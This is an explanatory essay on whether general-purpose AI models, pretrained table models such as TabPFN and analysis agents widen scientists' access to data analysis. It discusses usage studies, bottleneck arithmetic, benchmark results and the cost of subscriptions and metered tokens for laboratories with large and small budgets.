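# Widening access to machine learning across the sciences: the claims, the evidence and the risks of concentrated access

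## What wider access means and how it can be measured

In machine learning, programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Scientists have used it for decades, but they mostly built one model for each problem, which required programming skill, labelled examples and plenty of computing time. With general-purpose models, a company trains a model once on broad data, and other people then use it for many tasks with little or no further training. The best-known examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A soil ecologist can describe her measurements to one of them in ordinary English, ask for a suitable statistical test and get code that runs it.

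Many people believe AI will democratise science, so that researchers will no longer need a specialist colleague, a large budget or a famous laboratory to do sophisticated analysis. When OpenAI offered researchers free ChatGPT accounts, it wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". However, it opened the programme only to universities with a high level of research activity. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that cheap AI tools may give researchers in poorer institutions and countries "a level of capability previously restricted to elite laboratories". UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, is more guarded.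 Its *Science, technology and innovation in the age of AI* calls the benefits "significant but uneven" and asks governments to widen access to skills, data and computing.

The usual reply is that existing inequalities determine who can use a new tool. Chesterman and Loy concede much of this, noting that many researchers lack reliable internet or electricity, most systems work best in English, and many tools run on models that a company owns and hosts. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, go further and argue that social and institutional factors are often the main constraint. They name four barriers: poor collaboration between machine learning researchers and other scientists, a preference for narrow applications over shared computational problems, data scattered across incompatible formats, and unequal infrastructure. They write that the benefits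 have so far gone mainly to fields that already had good data and a well-organised community. They attribute much of the success of AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, to a recurring contest that had already defined the problem and how to score it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects machines that automate research to make science faster and cheaper, but warns that they could also concentrate scientific power.

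The optimists and the critics can both be right about the same laboratory, because they mostly describe different things. The optimists mostly describe what a tool could do for someone who has it and can work with it, while the critics mostly describe who has it and what else that person needs to make it useful.

### Four meanings of democratisation

The word "democratisation" is part of the trouble. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) examines how AI companies use it and identifies four different aims.

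Democratising *use* means making it easier for a wide range of people to use AI, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet connections. Democratising *development* means letting more people help design and build it. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, over a year. Democratising *profits* means sharing the money AI makes more widely. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would require companies that sign it to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year those profits pass a large threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means sharing more widely the power to decide how people use, build, share and regulate AI.

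The four kinds of democratisation can conflict. If the public would rather keep a system out of general circulation, democratic governance calls for restrictions that get in the way of open development. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from running it, and someone with bad intentions could use it to find new toxins. If a small group ran the tool under controls, the resulting medicines could still reach everyone who needs them. Seger and colleagues therefore warn against treating wider access as good in itself, or as the whole of democratisation.

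By contrast, free accounts for scientists widen only the use of a model. The company still trains the model, owns it and sets the rules.

Research on AI in science deals almost entirely with use, partly because researchers can count accounts, messages and citations but have no obvious way to count a share in governance. From here on, "democratisation" means wider use unless stated otherwise.

### Access, adoption and returns

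"Wider use" can mean three things. *Access* means that a scientist could use the tool if she chose to. *Adoption* is whether she uses it, how often and for what. *Returns* are what she gets out of it, such as time, papers, citations or discoveries. People often treat a figure for one of these as proof of another.

The legal right to use a model does not guarantee the means to use it. UNCTAD cites an estimate that about 55% of available AI models had publicly available parameters in April 2025. Anyone may download such an open-weight model, but Seger and colleagues point out that a large one takes a great deal of computing power to run. A scientist with a slow connection and an old laptop would struggle to download or run it.

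Adoption varies even among scientists who have access. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google with several universities, drew on about 15 million interactions with Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day, a high share for a new tool. Depth of use also varies. OpenAI found that, among scientists using ChatGPT, nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest fifth of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for the rest.

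The democratisation claim is about analysis, but scientists do not necessarily adopt a tool for that work. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported in January, from the company's own figures, that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT most for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculations. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) later studied 1,819 scientists with free accounts and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The figures for Claude are different. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers some 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary of it, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of use in the ordinary chat product and 48.1% in Claude Code, the programming version. People who choose a coding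 tool presumably already code, so the second figure may reveal little about scientists who cannot. The researchers in Anthropic's study rated generating ideas and collecting data as their most important tasks, but used Claude rather little for either.

Adoption can also spread without much return. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that AI may open up "the artifacts of research without democratizing the capability to produce it". For example, a doctoral student may get a regression table without ever learning to judge it. The paper cites two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. Average learning was the same with and without the model, but students who had it write their solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations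 understood more. Students with equal access and equal hours of use can therefore get quite different returns.

Some returns also shrink as others catch up. Castellacci and colleagues describe a simulation of academic publishing in which early adopters gain at first, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone as submissions increase. Junior staff at less prestigious institutions lose most. This is only a simulation, but similar logic applies to any contest with a fixed number of prizes.

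It also matters which return one counts. The same paper lists five measures of research productivity, which have not all changed in the same way. Papers per researcher have risen, citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, and experiments on writing and coding tasks show clear gains. Novelty and breakthroughs show no matching rise. This contrast is probably weaker than it looks, because the studies cited for those two measures date from 2011 to 2023. They describe a long trend that began well before researchers had chatbots, and cannot show how chatbots affected it.

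### When a tool levels and when it does not

When everybody has the tool and uses it, the gaps between laboratories narrow if those who started with less gain more, which is a *levelling effect*. The gaps widen if those who already had skill, data or money gain more, which is a *complementing effect*.

Castellacci and colleagues report that less-skilled workers gained most in experiments on writing and coding, which is evidence for levelling. A widely repeated finding that points the other way should be set aside. UNCTAD reports, without naming the study, that the output of top researchers nearly doubled with AI while the bottom third saw little benefit. The figures match those in "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery and Product Innovation", a paper by a former doctoral student at MIT. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor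 state that they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Complementing effects may well exist, but this paper is not evidence for them.

A little arithmetic shows why both effects are possible. Let a project take one unit of time, and let a share *s* of that time be analysis. The rest, 1 − *s*, goes on things like growing cells, waiting for deliveries and arguing about the design. If a model makes the analysis *k* times faster, analysis now takes *s*/*k* and everything else takes as long as before. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by

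speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component improves a whole machine. Here it can describe the effect of a bottleneck. However large *k* becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *s*), because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

Suppose three laboratories start using a model to analyse their data. The first has its own statistician, so its analysis was already quick and the model only doubles the speed. The second has nobody trained in statistics. Its members used to spend weeks teaching themselves a method or waiting for help from another department, and the model makes that stage ten times faster. The third laboratory's analysis also becomes ten times faster, but most of its project time is spent waiting for chemicals that arrive late. Before using the model, the first laboratory finished ten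 projects in a decade and the other two finished four each.

| Laboratory | *s* | *k* | Project speed-up | Projects per decade before | Projects per decade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own statistician | 0.3 | 2 | 1.18 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Without a statistician | 0.3 | 10 | 1.37 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Held back by reagents | 0.1 | 10 | 1.10 | 4 | 4.4 |

The laboratory without a statistician gains twice as much, in percentage terms, as the one that has one. This is levelling, and it happens because the model supplies what the laboratory lacked. (A laboratory with no statistician would probably also spend a larger share of its time on analysis. If that share, *s*, were 0.5, its speed-up would be 1.82.) The laboratory short of reagents is just as poor and has the same model, but it falls further behind. Even an infinitely fast analyst would only raise its speed-up to 1.11. A model helps a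 group catch up only if it relieves the constraint that holds the group back, and poor laboratories are often held back by constraints that no language model can relieve.

Whether the gap narrowed also depends on the measure. Before the model arrived, the laboratory with a statistician finished 2.5 times as many projects as the one without. It now finishes about 2.1 times as many, so the relative gap has shrunk, but the absolute gap has grown from 6 projects to 6.3. The reagent-limited laboratory falls further behind on both measures, with the ratio rising from 2.5 to 2.7 and the difference from 6 projects to 7.4.

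Real values of *k* are hard to find. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study by Liao and colleagues, gives estimates from 251 scientists whom the OpenAI team surveyed. They thought that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. If coding were 30% of a project, a threefold gain would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.25. The scientists' estimates are guesses by people who had signed up for an AI programme, and one outside researcher quoted in the article doubts that people can judge their own productivity at all. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which is a speed-up of about 1.2 in a 40-hour week. That figure is also self-reported, but it is about the size one would expect from the formula.

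The formula leaves out the time spent checking the model's answers. About 45% of the scientists in the OpenAI survey said that time spent checking or correcting these answers limited the model's value. This time adds a term to the denominator, and the laboratory without a statistician is least equipped to check quickly. If checking took 12% of the old project time, that laboratory's speed-up would drop from 1.37 to 1.18. Its advantage over the laboratory with a statistician would disappear, assuming the statistician needs almost no time to check. Skipping the checks would preserve the original speed-up but leave the model's errors uncorrected.

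It also holds the project fixed, although scientists change their projects and can move towards questions where the model helps most. Codreanu and colleagues found a shift towards safer questions. They also found that physical experiments and validation had become the bottleneck, leaving a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's *Scientific American* article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, drew the same conclusion from their study.

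Differences between fields follow the same pattern. In Anthropic's economic scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with present models, and rises up to 15 or 16 times if AI takes over every non-physical step. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. Anthropic presents its figures as scenarios built on assumptions, not as forecasts. By the simple formula, a sixteenfold gain would require about 94% of a project's time to be work that a model can do, which is conceivable for a theorist but hard to picture for someone who breeds mice.

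### Separating effects from coincidence

Usage logs measure adoption, and surveys collect opinions about the benefits. Neither shows what would have happened without the tool, and scientists who adopt AI early may well have been more successful already. Researchers have several methods for dealing with this problem, and most of the evidence on who gains comes from three of them.

A *before-and-after comparison with a control group*, which economists call difference-in-differences, follows adopters and non-adopters over the same years. Suppose laboratories that adopt a tool go from 10 papers a year to 14, while similar laboratories without it go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is two papers a year, the difference between the two increases. This assumes that both groups' output would have grown by the same amount without the tool.

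Studies with *fixed effects* essentially compare the same scientist in years with the tool and years without it. This removes the influence of whatever stays constant about her, such as her talent or native language, and usually of whatever changes for everybody in a given year. It doesn't remove the influence of something that changes for her alone around the time she starts using the tool. If she won a large grant in the year she started using AI, the estimated effect of AI will include some of the effect of the grant.

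A *randomised trial* avoids the problem by offering the tool to people at random. Analysing it *by assignment* means comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. People who take up an offer are keener than those who ignore it, so dropping the latter would bring back the bias that randomisation removed. The drawback is that the result combines access and returns in a single figure. If an offer raises a group's average output by 2% and only 40% of the group use the tool, the gain among users is about 5%, provided that the offer had no effect on the rest.

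Companies sometimes create the conditions for such a trial by accident. OpenAI allocated the first 10,000 places in its programme by lottery, so researchers could in principle compare the winners with eligible applicants who lost. It then announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it was switching to first come, first served for the next 50,000 grants, which favours the quickest applicants. Even a perfect analysis of the lottery would cover only people at research-intensive universities who wanted the tool enough to apply, while the democratisation claim is largely about everyone else.

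## How general-purpose models stand in for specialist skill

Whether a model helps someone outside those universities depends on which parts of an analysis it makes unnecessary. For example, an ecologist at a small college has no programmer or statistician. Over one summer she surveyed 500 plots, 20 in each of 25 meadows. Her spreadsheet has one row per plot, with the number of plant species, the soil's acidity, moisture and nitrogen content, the slope, and the date the farmer mowed. She wants to predict how many species grow in meadows she has not visited, and to find out whether later mowing helps.

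### The steps of a conventional analysis

She would start by cleaning the data. Some values are missing, one assistant recorded nitrogen in the wrong units, and a zero for moisture sometimes means the probe failed. She knows this because she was there, but she would normally need a programmer to correct the errors in a way others could repeat. Data cleaning also differs between fields. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of removing instrument noise from measurements of individual cells in biology and correcting the background in microscopy.

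Next she would choose a model, which takes experience. Linear regression is easy to interpret, but it assumes straight-line relationships, and plant diversity often peaks at moderate fertility. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, can follow such a curve. But they can also fit random noise in a dataset of only 500 rows.

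Tuning means choosing the settings that a model does not learn from the data, such as the number and depth of the trees. Four values for each of four settings make 256 combinations, and trying every combination on five different divisions of the data means fitting 1,280 models. A computer does the fitting, but someone has to write the program and know which settings are worth trying.

Validation needs more judgement. Suppose she hides 100 plots at random, fits the model to the other 400 and compares its predictions with the true counts. Each hidden plot then has about 15 neighbours from its own meadow among the 400, so the score measures how well the model predicts new plots in familiar meadows (a case of data leakage). She wants to know about new meadows, and should hide whole meadows at a time. Plots in one meadow also resemble each other, so 500 rows contain less information than they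 seem to. For estimating an average, statisticians use the correction

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of rows, *m* the number in each group and *ρ* the correlation between rows in the same group. If *ρ* is 0.3, her 500 plots are worth about 75 independent ones. A statistician would have asked about this before the fieldwork began.

The last step is to interpret the results. Farmers may mow fertile meadows early because the grass grows faster there, and fertile meadows tend to have fewer species anyway. A model could then predict the number of species well from the mowing date even if mowing had no effect on that number.

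Choosing and tuning a model are the easiest steps to automate, because a computer can score every attempt. Deciding what the score should measure is much harder to automate, because it depends on the research question and on how the researcher collected the data.

### Looking up a prediction

Sometimes a scientist can skip the modelling because somebody else has already done it. A biologist who has a protein's sequence can often find its predicted shape in the AlphaFold database. Many other fields have similar resources. Codreanu and colleagues compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models that make predictions, generate data or classify things. They found that these models and language models complement each other, with scientists using language models for general analysis, coding and work on manuscripts.

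The ecologist never measured clay content, but she could enter her plots' coordinates into a global soil map and get an estimate for each plot, ideally with a margin of error. She can do this without a programmer, as long as she matches the map's coordinate system and reads the margin of error.

The map may still be too coarse. If it has one value for each 250-metre square, all 20 plots in a small meadow could get the same number, which cannot explain any difference between them. Mapmakers also often predict soil partly from vegetation seen by satellite, so if she finds that mapped soil predicts vegetation, some of that relationship may come from how they made the map. And no database contains species counts for meadows that nobody has surveyed. She can look up values to add another column to her table, but she still needs a model of that table to answer her question.

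### A pretrained model for tables

TabPFN (short for "tabular prior-data fitted network"), from the company Prior Labs, is a general-purpose model for tables that removes most of the work of choosing and tuning a model. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) generated a large collection of synthetic tables, the "prior data", and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to solve the prediction problem in each.

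For every table, a program first invents a mechanism. This might be a chain of causes in which one column affects another and both affect the answer. The program generates rows from the mechanism and hides some of the answers. The network receives the complete rows, predicts the hidden answers, and has its parameters adjusted according to its errors. Then the program invents a new mechanism and the process starts again. Training tries to minimise

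loss = average of −log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *D* is the set of complete rows, *x* is a row with a hidden answer, *y* is that answer, and *q* is the probability the network gave to *y*. The loss is small when the network gives high probabilities to the right answers across many tables. Because the mechanism differs from table to table, the network has to work out from *D* which mechanisms are plausible and cannot rely on memorising one relationship.

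Suppose the artificial tables used to train the network came from only two mechanisms, equally common. In one, late mowing matters, and a late-mown plot is rich in species 80% of the time. In the other, mowing has no effect, and any plot is rich 50% of the time. A new table contains three late-mown plots, all of them rich. The chance of that is 0.8³ = 0.512 if mowing matters and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it does not, so the probability that mowing matters is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80. The best estimate of the chance that a fourth late-mown plot is rich is therefore 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is Bayesian inference, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that training pushes the network's output towards the same answer. The real collection contains far too many mechanisms for anyone to do this calculation by hand.

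To use the finished model, the ecologist gives it one table, containing her 500 plots with their species counts and the new plots without. *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models* has a clear account of what happens next. The network compares the incomplete rows with the complete ones and returns a range of probable values for every missing count, in a single pass and without changing its parameters. (By default the latest version makes eight predictions, on reordered copies of the table, and combines them.)

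That version came out on 14 September 2026. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) gives its limits as a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version and 10,000 rows and 500 columns for the 2025 version in *Nature*. These limits are recommendations and somewhat flexible. *TabPFN-2.5* (Prior Labs, 2025) gave 50,000 rows for a version that the company now lists at 100,000. The ecologist's table would have fitted into any of these versions, although the first could only sort things into classes, not predict a count.

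TabPFN-3.5 also does some of the data preparation. It marks blank cells before filling them with the column's average, and it encodes each value partly by its rank within the column. Taking the logarithm of a skewed column doesn't change the ranks, so she has less need to decide whether to transform her nitrogen values. However, the model cannot distinguish a zero caused by a broken probe from a real measurement of zero.

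On TabArena, a set of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 scored 130 Elo points above AutoGluon, a program that automatically tries out and combines many models, and took a fifth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN-3.5, ran these tests itself. On four of the seven benchmarks in its report, the top-ranked version was TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which users cannot download and can reach only through the company's paid services or online interface.

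How well the method suits the ecologist depends on the structure of her data. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), which tested TabPFN on soil mapping within single fields, mentions the claim that the model works particularly well on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If true, that is encouraging for someone with 500. But her rows come in groups, and she wants predictions for new groups. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, several of whom also contributed to TabPFN, compared 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which posed this problem. Pretrained table models did very well when the rows were independent, but fell behind carefully tuned conventional models when the test rows came from an unseen group or a later period.

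Prior Labs trained version 3.5 of TabPFN on more artificial grouped data. The company reports that tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data overall, but that TabPFN matches them when tables of more than 100,000 rows are excluded. The ecologist's table is small, so she might lose nothing by using TabPFN, though the company's procedure for grouped data differed slightly from the benchmark's. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* suggests that TabPFN's advantage may be smaller in medicine too.

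She still has to choose the columns. TabPFN can't take into account that two plots lie five metres apart unless a column contains that information. *Kriging prior Regression* (2025) argues for adding such columns by kriging, a method that estimates the value at one place from measurements nearby. Someone trained in spatial statistics would think of this, but a beginner probably would not. The margins of error also depend on the artificial tables. If none of them resembled data from a meadow, the model could give narrow margins around wrong predictions. TabPFN might predict species counts well, but its predictions alone would not show whether later mowing causes them to rise.

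The licence allows academic use without charge but forbids commercial use, including commercial use of the model's predictions. If a developer paid her to survey a building site, she would need a commercial agreement before putting those predictions in her report. Running TabPFN takes only a few lines of Python, but she does not know Python.

### Reusing an image or sequence model

Suppose a researcher has 500 photographs of her plots and wants to sort them into five types of vegetation. That is far too few to train an image network from scratch, but she can use one that other people have already trained on enormous collections of images. Such a network turns any photograph into a list of numbers that describe its shapes and textures. She can leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on those numbers.

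Prior Labs took a similar approach when it tested TabPFN on 20 datasets that combined tables with images. A pretrained network, DINOv3, converted each image into numbers, a standard statistical method compressed these to 30, and TabPFN treated the 30 numbers as extra columns. For the ecologist's five types, a simple linear classifier on 30 numbers would have 5 × (30 + 1) = 155 parameters to learn, whereas a full image network has many millions. This is why a few hundred labelled photographs can be enough, and why pretrained models have spread in pathology and radiology, where a doctor has to label the images.

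The same approach works for DNA and protein sequences. A model trained on many sequences turns each new one into numbers, and a laboratory needs only a modest set of measurements to link those numbers to, say, how well an enzyme tolerates heat. If the numbers are not informative enough, a specialist can adjust the pretrained network itself, which usually improves the fit but requires some of the tuning that the simpler approach avoids.

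The model takes a set of labelled examples and labels the rest. Some of the skill still has to come from the specialist. A botanist has to label the photographs consistently, and that may be the hardest part of the project to replace. A museum has curators who know what the specimens are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that Arthur Porto's team at the Florida Museum of Natural History uses AI tools to turn photographs of specimens into searchable databases.

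These classifiers tend to fail when new images look unlike the original collection, as infrared or microscope images might. They also learn shortcuts. If she photographed the wet meadows with her phone and the dry ones with a camera, the classifier could learn to recognise the device. Testing on whole meadows she left out of training would expose some of these problems, but only if the test photographs came from both devices.

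### Handing the analysis to an agent

An agent can in principle take over every step that involves a computer. The ecologist uploads her spreadsheet and describes in English what she wants. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message or the result, changes the program and tries again. She gets back the code, some charts and a written conclusion. The agent could also install TabPFN or an image model for her, so she wouldn't need to know Python.

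Three tests from 2026 give an idea of how often this works. Zhang and colleagues collected 647 candidate tasks from published papers and working laboratories and kept the 98 that passed their checks. These 98 tasks covered biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and the agents received raw or imperfect data with no instructions on how to analyse them. *DSAgentBench* (2026) required agents to complete whole data-science projects by operating a computer desktop. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) used BixBench, a set of computational biology questions that require analysing real data.

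| Source | What the score measures | Best agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Average marks out of 100 | 57.4 | Weakest of 13 agents: 22.1 |
| *DSAgentBench* | Success rate | 56.7% | Three people: 85.1% |
| *Rethinking the AI Scientist* | Correct open answers | 48.8% | GPT-5: 22.9% |

The 57.4 is an average of partial marks, not the percentage of tasks the agent solved. An agent that did every task half right would score 50, and so would one that did half the tasks perfectly and failed the rest. The difference matters to the ecologist because a half-right analysis can easily produce a wrong conclusion. The marker was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same AI model that the winning agent used. Zhang and colleagues hid the agents' identities from it, but it may still give higher marks to work that resembles its own. The runner-up, which used Anthropic's Opus 5, was only 0.07 points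 behind, so the order of the top two means very little.

A model's results also depend on the software it runs in. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. One model scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and another scored 15 points higher in Codex. On BixBench, the system that scored 48.8% was the one the paper's own team had built for biological analysis. A scientist with access to a good model can therefore get poor results by using it in the wrong program, and would have no easy way to find out.

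Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, so today's agents would probably score higher. The types of failure are more informative than the total scores. Zhang and colleagues found that agents had trouble turning scientific knowledge into a procedure for the task, combining different kinds of evidence, and correcting their own mistakes. In *DSAgentBench*, the hardest parts were obtaining the data, validating the model and evaluating the results. Validation is also where the ecologist most needs help. If she forgets to mention that the plots are grouped in meadows, an agent may split them at random and report a score that is too high.

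Long analyses add another difficulty. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) divided a real project on fruit flies into seven tasks and tested agents on each task and on the whole sequence. Agents did better on single stages than on the full pipeline. This is to be expected, because an agent with a 90% chance of getting each of seven independent stages right would complete all seven correctly only 48% of the time. A scientist can stop errors from spreading by checking the result after every stage, but this most reliable way to use an agent also requires the most from her.

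In one respect, the tests were easier than working in the ecologist's office would be. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a computer with all the necessary software installed and a task description that specialists had reviewed for completeness. The ecologist would write her own description, and might leave out details she did not know were important. *Collider-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published analyses from the Large Hadron Collider, starts from the related observation that much scientific work is mechanical once somebody has made the choices that define it.

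The ecologist cannot read the agent's code, but she can check its work in other ways. She can ask the agent to test the model on whole meadows left out of its training, to plot the raw data, and to repeat the analysis with the species counts shuffled. If the model still appears to predict the shuffled counts, something is wrong with the test. None of this requires programming, but she has to know that such checks exist.

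### What scientists hand over in practice

Scientists with easy access to a strong model use it mostly for reading, learning, writing and communication rather than analysis. In a study for OpenAI, Liao and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort more than 580,000 research messages by activity. The 1,819 scientists in the study sent an average of about 320 messages each, through ordinary chats, a mode for longer tasks and Codex. On average, reading and learning made up 28% of a scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

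Other counts give different proportions. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI figures for June and July in which reading accounted for over 35% of ChatGPT requests and writing for over 30%, while software development made up nearly 30% of Codex use. It compares these with Google's study, in which data analysis and modelling made up 42% of Gemini interactions. The two companies have different users and sort requests into different categories, so the gap may be due as much to the categories as to differences in what scientists do. How much analysis scientists delegate therefore remains uncertain, even with millions of records.

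Scientists use ChatGPT to think about what to study. About 68% had sent at least three messages on research ideas. They asked the model to refine an existing idea in about 36% of these messages, gave it a specific problem to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose the question in 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for proposals more often when exploring a direction, and supplied the idea themselves more often when working out a particular question.

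Scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests. The share was 38% for writing and 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for greater expertise. This suggests that they treat the model somewhat like a junior colleague whose work needs checking, but a follow-up may reflect a bad answer rather than a careful scientist. The log also doesn't show when scientists checked an answer in a textbook or discarded it.

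About one in seven participants (251) answered the survey. They estimated that work of the same quality would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, with ratios from 1.35 for research administration to 2.83 for research software. The overall estimated saving is much larger than the seven hours a week in Google's survey, perhaps because people were thinking only of the tasks they used ChatGPT for, not their whole week. The difficulty they mentioned most often was the time needed to check and correct the output. EconoTimes notes that the estimates were not based on a comparison with a group that worked without the tools.

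Almost all of them (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. For a discovery that would take ten years without AI, half expected it to take four to seven years with AI, and 22% expected it to take less than three. Among mathematicians and statisticians, 31% expected less than three years, compared with 10% of engineers, which fits the idea that physical work limits the gains.

OpenAI was studying its own product. Two of the three authors work there, one of whom is also a professor at Duke University, and the third is a paid contractor. To protect privacy, nobody on the team read the messages, so they could not check the classifier's decisions by hand. Outside researchers raised this weakness in 许's article. The volunteers were probably also heavy users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics from 1.3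 million people, or only six or seven each. The volunteers worked at research-intensive universities, where most could probably have found a statistician nearby.

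## What access costs, and who pays for it

The scientists in OpenAI's study had free accounts. The ecologist would normally have to pay, in one of three ways. A subscription costs a fixed sum each month and limits how much she can use the model. With metered access, which many agents and specialist programs use to connect to a model, the company charges for every token that goes in or out. Or she could rent or buy computers to train a model or run a downloaded one, in which case she would pay for the machines even while they stood idle.

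Subscriptions are the easiest cost to budget for. ChatGPT Plus usually costs $20 a month, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving away ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to students*. Heavier users can buy one of two Pro plans, at $100 and $200 a month (Yotta Labs, 2026). Metered bills are harder to predict because a scientist rarely knows in advance how many tokens a task will take.

### How a metered bill adds up

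For a task that she runs *N* times, the bill is

cost = *N* × (tokens in × input price + tokens out × output price)

Input tokens are the user's question, data and any attached documents. Output tokens are what the model writes, usually including its reasoning before it answers. Companies quote a price per million tokens for each, and output costs about five times as much as input.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5, the model one step below the company's best generally available one. The session uses 50,000 input tokens at $4 per million, which cost $0.20, and 15,000 output tokens at $20 per million, which cost $0.30. Anthropic charges another $0.08 for running the agent for an hour, so the total is $0.58. A research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, so Opus 5.5 can read a hundred papers for $50.

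Long agent tasks cost much more than these examples suggest. A language model doesn't remember the previous step, so the software around it normally sends the whole conversation again each time. If every step adds *a* tokens and the task takes *n* steps, the total input is

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

With 2,000 new tokens per step and 100 steps, the final transcript is 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 10.1 million input tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

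Companies reduce this cost through caching: they store the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. Suppose the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, or 50,000 in total. The table gives the cost of the whole run at Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in September.

| | Opus 5.5, no caching | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
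|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input (0.2 million tokens) | $0.80 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Repeated input (9.9 million) | $39.60 | $1.98 | $1.98 | $9.90 |
| Output (0.05 million) | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Total | $41.40 | $3.98 | $5.98 | $14.90 |

Caching cuts the cost of the run to about a tenth. Astra's advertised prices are only 25% above those of Claude Fable 5.2, but this run costs two and a half times as much on Astra, because OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens of cached input and Anthropic charges $0.20. (The Astra column uses OpenAI's rates for short prompts. Long ones cost more.) The ecologist probably wouldn't notice this on a price list. Anthropic's cheapest cache also lasts only five minutes, so if her agent waits ten minutes for a simulation to finish, she pays to store the conversation again.

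### A laboratory's yearly bill

A hypothetical laboratory has four people who each work 220 days a year. In the lightest case, they use only chat subscriptions. In the heaviest, each person starts five of the 100-step runs every working day, and together they start 4,400 a year. Five runs a day is a lot for a field ecologist but perhaps not for a computational biologist.

I compare the bills with two annual budgets. The first is $250,000, the long-standing ceiling for a simplified grant budget at the US National Institutes of Health. The second is $5,000, which is what a scientist in a poor country has each year if a $15,000 international grant must last three years.

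| Use by four people | Yearly bill | Share of $250,000 | Share of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus for everyone | $960 | 0.4% | 19% |
| One $0.58 agent session each per day | $510 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Five long runs each per day, Opus 5.5 | $17,512 | 7% | 350% |
| Five long runs each per day, Fable 5.2 | $26,312 | 11% | 526% |

The budgets are not quite comparable, since the American one usually has to cover some salaries. Even so, the American laboratory could easily afford subscriptions, and could pay for heavy use of agents by giving up something modest. The other laboratory would have to consider carefully whether to buy subscriptions and could not afford to run agents on that scale.

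Occasional use costs less. If the ecologist needed 20 long runs to analyse her summer's data, she would pay about $80 on Opus 5.5. Either budget could cover that, and a consultant would charge far more in most countries.

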